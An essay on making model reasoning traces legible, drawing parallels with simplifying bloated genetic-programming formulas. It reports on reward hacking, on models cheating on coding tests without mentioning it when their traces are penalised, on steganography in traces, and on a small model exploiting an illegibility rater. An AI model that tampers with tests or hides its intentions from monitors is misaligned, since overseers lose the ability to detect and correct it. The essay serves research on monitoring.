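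The equation accounts for only about half the variation in the scores, and it can't be right for large programs. It would give a tree of 199 nodes and 99 arithmetic operations a score of −10. Size probably matters more than anything else in a badly bloated tree. Virgolin and colleagues capped their evolved trees at 100 nodes because nobody could interpret a larger one.

They then ran GP with two goals, low error and a high readability score, and compared it with GP run for low error and small size. Using the readability score typically produced longer formulas with fewer functions and nestings, and these usually fitted the training data better. On the Tower dataset, the more accurate formulas from the readability runs had a median of 9 nodes and lost 3.8 points for complexity, the same as a 9-node formula with only arithmetic would lose. Those from the size runs had a median of 6 nodes but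 lost 8.4 points, and their training error was higher (0.37 compared with 0.29). Functions such as sine help a very short formula fit the data, so a search that penalises only size tends to use more of them.

Virgolin and colleagues did not show these evolved formulas to the public, so the better scores are predictions. In their follow-up, *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)* (2021), 61 engineering students repeatedly chose the more readable of two formulas while GP was running. A small neural network learned each student's preferences, and GP used its estimates as the second goal.

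By the network's estimates, most students ranked formulas in a similar order, though some pairs of students disagreed strongly. On a scale where 0 means identical rankings and 1 means no relation, two students' rankings differed by 0.13 on average. The difference between a student's ranking and a ranking by size was 0.25.

At the end, the students compared formulas of similar accuracy without knowing which method had produced them. When the formulas were simple, the students had no clear preference. Among more complex formulas for house prices, they preferred the personalised ones to the size-minimised ones by about 20 percentage points. For credit decisions, they preferred the size-minimised ones by about 7 points. The credit formulas used almost only arithmetic, so little besides size could make one harder to read than another. The study may overstate the importance of size, because the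 screen showed each formula's size beside it.

### Shorthand that saves nothing

A length penalty counts tokens, so it doesn't measure anything else that makes a trace hard to read. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with a length penalty and a reward for keeping to one language. The clipped notes V3.2 wrote on 1a3orn's animal puzzles could be a response to the length penalty, so 1a3orn checked whether the shorthand saved tokens.

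In one trace, V3.2 gave each animal a short name. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a single token for many common words, so a shorter spelling can cost more:

| Full name | Tokens | Short name | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

1a3orn then took a later passage of 92 tokens and wrote out the shortened words in full. The full version was 89 tokens, so the abbreviations had made the passage slightly longer as well as harder to read.

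Pressure to save tokens should not lead a model to invent a code that leaves out letters. But people who take notes by hand or on a keyboard do save effort that way, which supports 1a3orn's view that V3.2 is imitating their notes.

This test covers one set of abbreviations and one passage. Leaving out verbs does save tokens, and the length penalty may well have made terse notes more common. To find out, someone would have to compare V3.2 with a copy trained without the penalty.

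Dense text need not be hard to read. A good essay by Orwell, one of 1a3orn's examples, contains far more information per sentence than most traces and is still clear. Models could therefore write much shorter traces in ordinary English. But a length penalty does not favor clear English over shorthand of the same length.

### Should models be allowed to ramble?

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues against penalising length at all. He wants models to "blather and babble freely" instead of choosing their words carefully. A model that routinely chooses its words to save space might also start choosing them to avoid suspicion.

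Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, points out that long traces leave more room for steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text. Suppose a model needs to pass itself 20 bits of hidden information. In a 100-word trace, it has to hide one bit in every five words, which might produce odd phrasing. In a 2,000-word trace, it has to hide only one bit in every hundred words, which a reader would be much less likely to notice.

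Biddulph agrees with Finnveden that hidden content is the danger but draws the opposite conclusion about penalties. He expects a length penalty to remove most vestigial reasoning, but advises against one because it would reward a model for packing more reasoning into fewer tokens, which hidden codes can do. He also sees some value in vestigial text, which he compares to fossils. With a length penalty, the model that approved Canadians' loans would probably end up writing no trace at all, while its useless remarks give some unreliable evidence of how it once reached its decisions.

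Finnveden is right about capacity, but capacity matters only if the model has a working code and some reason to use it. A trace of a few hundred words already has room for a short hidden message, so a length penalty would have to be severe to prevent one. Kokotajlo's argument depends on whether penalties make models choose their words carefully. V3.2's abbreviations suggest that they don't always, since a model choosing its words to save tokens would have written "Dog".

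A simpler worry is that a length penalty could discourage a model from admitting that it plans to cheat on a task. If the model can cheat without writing the plan down, the sentence admitting it lengthens the trace like any other. The penalty then favours leaving it out, even though nobody intended to penalise honesty. How often this happens is an empirical question, and Biddulph calls for tests of whether length penalties increase steganography. He also suggests paraphrasing every sentence of the trace during training, which would destroy a code based on the exact choice of words while preserving the ordinary meaning.

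### Rewarding legibility

If brevity doesn't produce clarity, developers can try rewarding clarity itself. The difficulty is in measuring it.

The reward DeepSeek used for R1 measures the share of words in the trace that belong to the intended language. An English trace of 200 words, 10 of them Chinese, would score 0.95. This score is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but it detects only one kind of illegibility, language mixing. A trace that repeats "disclaim" and "illusions" would get a perfect score, and so would one that uses "watchers" for whoever is grading the model.

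The slight loss of performance that came with this reward is consistent with two explanations. The model may have found a mixture of languages that worked better than plain English or Chinese. Or, as 1a3orn suggests, it may have copied the notes of bilingual people, who mix languages when they work quickly, and lost some performance when training forced it away from the style it had learned.

V3.2 still writes an occasional Chinese phrase despite its own consistency reward. This isn't very surprising, because if the reward works like R1's, two Chinese words in a 2,000-word trace lower the score by only 0.001.

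Prover-verifier training rewards text for being easy to check, whatever its length. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, judges whether each is right. The prover gets a higher reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. Another prover is rewarded for getting wrong solutions accepted, so the verifier has to learn to check the argument and not just rely on a confident style. Since the verifier is weak, the first prover has to spell out steps that a stronger reader could do without.

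Schoen cites work of this kind as evidence that models perform somewhat worse when they have to be legible. If so, training that rewards only the answer will tend to make the text less legible. Another limitation is that the prover has to write a solution the verifier can check, which may not be how it found the answer. A mathematician can guess a result from a pattern and then publish a correct proof that doesn't describe the guess.

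A small experiment, posted on LessWrong, turned the problem round and rewarded illegibility. The experimenter trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO to solve mathematics problems in text that didn't look like mathematics or English. Claude 3.5 Haiku rated each trace on its mathematical content and the quality of its language, and the two ratings produced a score from 0 (legible) to 1 (illegible). These were some of the example scores:

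| Text | Illegibility |
|---|---|
| A quadratic equation solved in symbols | 0 |
| A brief description of the method in English | 0.33 |
| The solution in English with most vowels removed | 0.41 |
| A sentence about pleasant weather | 0.41 |
| Random characters | 1 |

The model soon learned to exploit a simple version of the rater by writing a long stretch of gibberish and then solving the problem in normal mathematics. The experimenter switched to a stricter rater, which found the lines that looked most like mathematical reasoning and scored only those. Under this rater, the model never learned to write traces that were both illegible and useful, even after about 4,000 training steps and a billion tokens.

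The reward itself may explain part of this failure. In the run with the stricter rater, a response in the right format earned

0.5 + illegibility × (1 + correctness),

where correctness is 1 or 0. A fully legible response therefore earned 0.5 whether its answer was right or wrong. A wrong answer with an illegibility of 0.6 earned 1.1, and a right one earned 1.7. Gibberish was worth more than good reasoning, so it makes sense that the model ended up writing nearly the same broken phrases for every problem. Its accuracy was only slightly higher than that of a model trained to answer without reasoning.

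Another run used the reward (0.5 + illegibility) × correctness, so wrong answers earned nothing. This time the model kept writing ordinary mathematics and raised its illegibility score a little by repeating the last line until it reached the length limit.

These results suggest that a small model doesn't easily find a private code that works, even when training rewards one. They come from one weak model and a few settings, as the experimenter stresses, and a larger model might explore further. The cheating matters beyond this experiment, because a rater that judges the trace as a whole might reward a readable passage that sits next to the text the model relies on. To prevent this, a legibility reward would have to depend on the least readable lines that affect the answer, and finding those requires the kind of causal test described earlier.

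### Penalising the content of a trace

Some developers have gone further and penalised particular content. Suppose a model can pass a coding task by tampering with the tests. The reward for passing is 1, and the penalty for mentioning the trick in the trace is 0.5. If the model can solve the task honestly only 30% of the time, its options are worth:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
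| Solves the task honestly | 0.3 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.5 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 |

Raising the penalty to 0.8 would make open cheating worth less than honest work, but silent cheating would still be worth 1. A penalty on the text can therefore change the text more than the behaviour.

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports an experiment of this kind, which Biddulph discusses. GPT-4o monitored the traces of a reasoning model during training on coding tasks, and the model got a lower reward when it triggered the monitor. The penalised model cheated less than a model trained without the penalty, and solved more tasks honestly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cases.

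The monitor in that experiment saw only the trace, not the model's edits to the code. OpenAI did this to isolate the effect of penalising traces, and a monitor that also checked the edits would have been harder to fool. In ordinary use, though, a monitor that read both traces and actions caught far more cheating than one that saw only the actions. OpenAI therefore advises developers not to put strong pressure on traces, since they could lose a good way to detect misbehaviour in return for a small gain in performance.

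Google has since reported a similar effect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. Over its course, the share of reward hacks (tricks that earn the reward without doing the task as intended) that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

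Over the same period, signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. Somebody who counted only the words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks mentioned in the trace would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

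In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway.

Keeping the penalty away from the trace may not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that training only on the final output can still make traces look safer than the model's behaviour is. One is generalisation, where a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start writing harmless-looking traces too, because the same weights produce both.

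The second involves credit assignment. Suppose half of a model's traces look harmless, and 90% of the outputs that follow them pass the check, compared with 60% of the outputs that follow the others. If training keeps only the responses that pass, the share of harmless-looking traces rises from 50% to 60%, although nobody scored the traces. Hitchhiking spreads useless words in the same way. The paper's two proposed countermeasures improved both task performance and the ability to monitor the model compared with ordinary training.

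### Simplifying programs after the run

GP users can also let programs bloat during the run and simplify the best one afterwards, as Koza was already doing in 1992. Banzhaf and Bakurov distinguish between methods that only observe a run and methods that intervene in it. Pruning the population during evolution is an intervention because the pruned programs become parents. Selection never acts on a copy simplified after the run, so simplifying it doesn't intervene in the search or distort it.

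Their own method belongs to the first group. It uses outputs that the system has to calculate anyway when it measures fitness:

1. Record the output of every subtree on all the training cases.
2. Find pairs of subtrees with the same outputs.
3. Replace the largest such subtree with the smallest one that matches it.
4. Repeat until no matching pairs remain.

The perfect program in the toy run is (x + ((x × x) + 1)) + (x − x). The whole tree and its left branch both output 1, 1, 3 and 7 on the four cases, so the method replaces the tree with that branch, which removes the intron x − x in a single step. Matching subtrees can also come from distant parts of a program. If one branch contains x + x + x and another contains 3 × x, the method replaces the longer version with the shorter one.

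Banzhaf and Bakurov tested this on five real regression problems, with 100 programs evolving for 100 generations and no depth limit. On average, the reduced programs were a third to a half the size of the originals. They also grew during the runs, though much more slowly than the originals, so some of the growth was in code that affected the output.

Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried a rougher reduction that treats two subtrees as equal if their outputs are close. At the 10% setting, a pair counts as equal if the difference between its outputs is among the smallest tenth of all such differences within that tree. The rougher reduction made programs 10 to 20 times smaller. The population's average error improved, perhaps because many mediocre programs contained harmful code, but the best programs got worse. On one problem, the exact method removed a branch that the program multiplied by zero,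 while the rougher settings reduced the whole program to a single node, which they found of little use even though it is as readable as a program can be.

Even exact simplification can change how a program handles new inputs, because it is exact only on the training cases. It therefore removes local introns. In the earlier examples, this improves the program that squares only numbers below 4, but harms the one that needs a line for handling negative inputs. In Banzhaf and Bakurov's runs, the exact version behaved differently in only about 1% of cases, mostly on one problem, which they attributed to rounding errors. A careful user would still compare the two versions on separate data.

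Algebraic simplification avoids this risk, since x + x + x equals 3 × x for every x, but it removes less. Virgolin and colleagues applied an algebra program to their final formulas for three datasets. The readability measure improved by a factor of 1.08 on average, and size hardly changed. The formulas were already short, so there may have been little left to simplify. Running the same program during evolution took far too long.

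### Pruning, rewriting and summarising traces

People who want to read a model's reasoning can also clean up a copy of the trace and leave training unchanged. For products, OpenAI suggests letting the model reason freely and having a separate model write a summary or cleaned-up version for users. This is an observing method in Banzhaf and Bakurov's sense, as long as nobody feeds the cleaned-up text or a score for it back into training.

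| Method | What the reader sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | The model's own sentences, with some removed | Removing a step that mattered, or a check that would have mattered on another problem |
| Rewriting | Every step, in clearer language | Replacing an odd word with the wrong meaning, or repairing a mistake |
| Summarising | A few main points | Choosing points that sound important instead of those that affected the answer |

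Pruning is the closest method to removing introns. It doesn't help with strange vocabulary or shorthand, but the model wrote every sentence that remains. Its weakness is deciding what to remove. Nikankin and colleagues found that a strong model that read whole traces chose worse than chance.

Rewriting can deal with shorthand, and many cases should be easy, such as "Dg" for the dog event. Rewriting words whose meaning has shifted is much riskier. Where a trace allows several incompatible readings, as Schoen finds with o3's, a rewriting model would have to choose one, and its clear English would show no sign of the doubt. A commenter on LessWrong would like someone to train a model to undo this drift, but that would require reliable examples of what the drifted words mean, which are hard to get.

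A clean rewrite can also be wrong when every word in the trace is ordinary. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 and writes that 60 + 42 is 92, but then answers 102. The rewriting model corrects the slip, so the reader sees a sound calculation that leads to the right answer. The slip shows that the answer didn't come from the written sum, and correcting it removes the only evidence of that. The model may have known the answer already or worked it out internally.

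Summaries have the same problem, and they can mislead even when they are accurate. In Arditi and colleagues' loan experiment, a faithful summary would report that the model rejected an American applicant for overspending. It would omit the nationality rule the model had learned, because the trace omitted it. Where a model uses dots or irrelevant sentences as room for computation, the text doesn't describe that computation, and a summarising model might supply its own explanation.

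In GP, a simplified program can replace the original. If a user runs the reduced formula from then on, the formula fully explains its outputs, and any mistake in the simplification will eventually produce a wrong output. A rewritten reasoning trace doesn't replace the original, because the model has already used the original text and its internal activations to produce its answer.

Researchers could try to get round this by giving the rewrite back to the model and asking for an answer. If the answer changes, the rewrite has probably lost something, though unfamiliar wording might also have caused the change. If the answer stays the same, the rewrite contains enough to reach it. The rewrite may still differ from the reasoning the model used the first time, since the rewriting model could have added good reasoning of its own.

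A better check would be to put deliberate errors in a trace before passing it to the rewriting model. Researchers could change 60 + 42 = 102 to 60 + 42 = 112, for example. A faithful rewrite would keep the 112, and one that restored 102 would show that the rewriting model was solving the problem itself. To test odd vocabulary, they could insert a made-up word whose meaning they had fixed in advance. These tests would measure whether the rewrite matches the trace. To find out whether the trace reflects how the original model reached its answer, researchers would still need to remove or alter steps in the original trace and see what happens to the answer.
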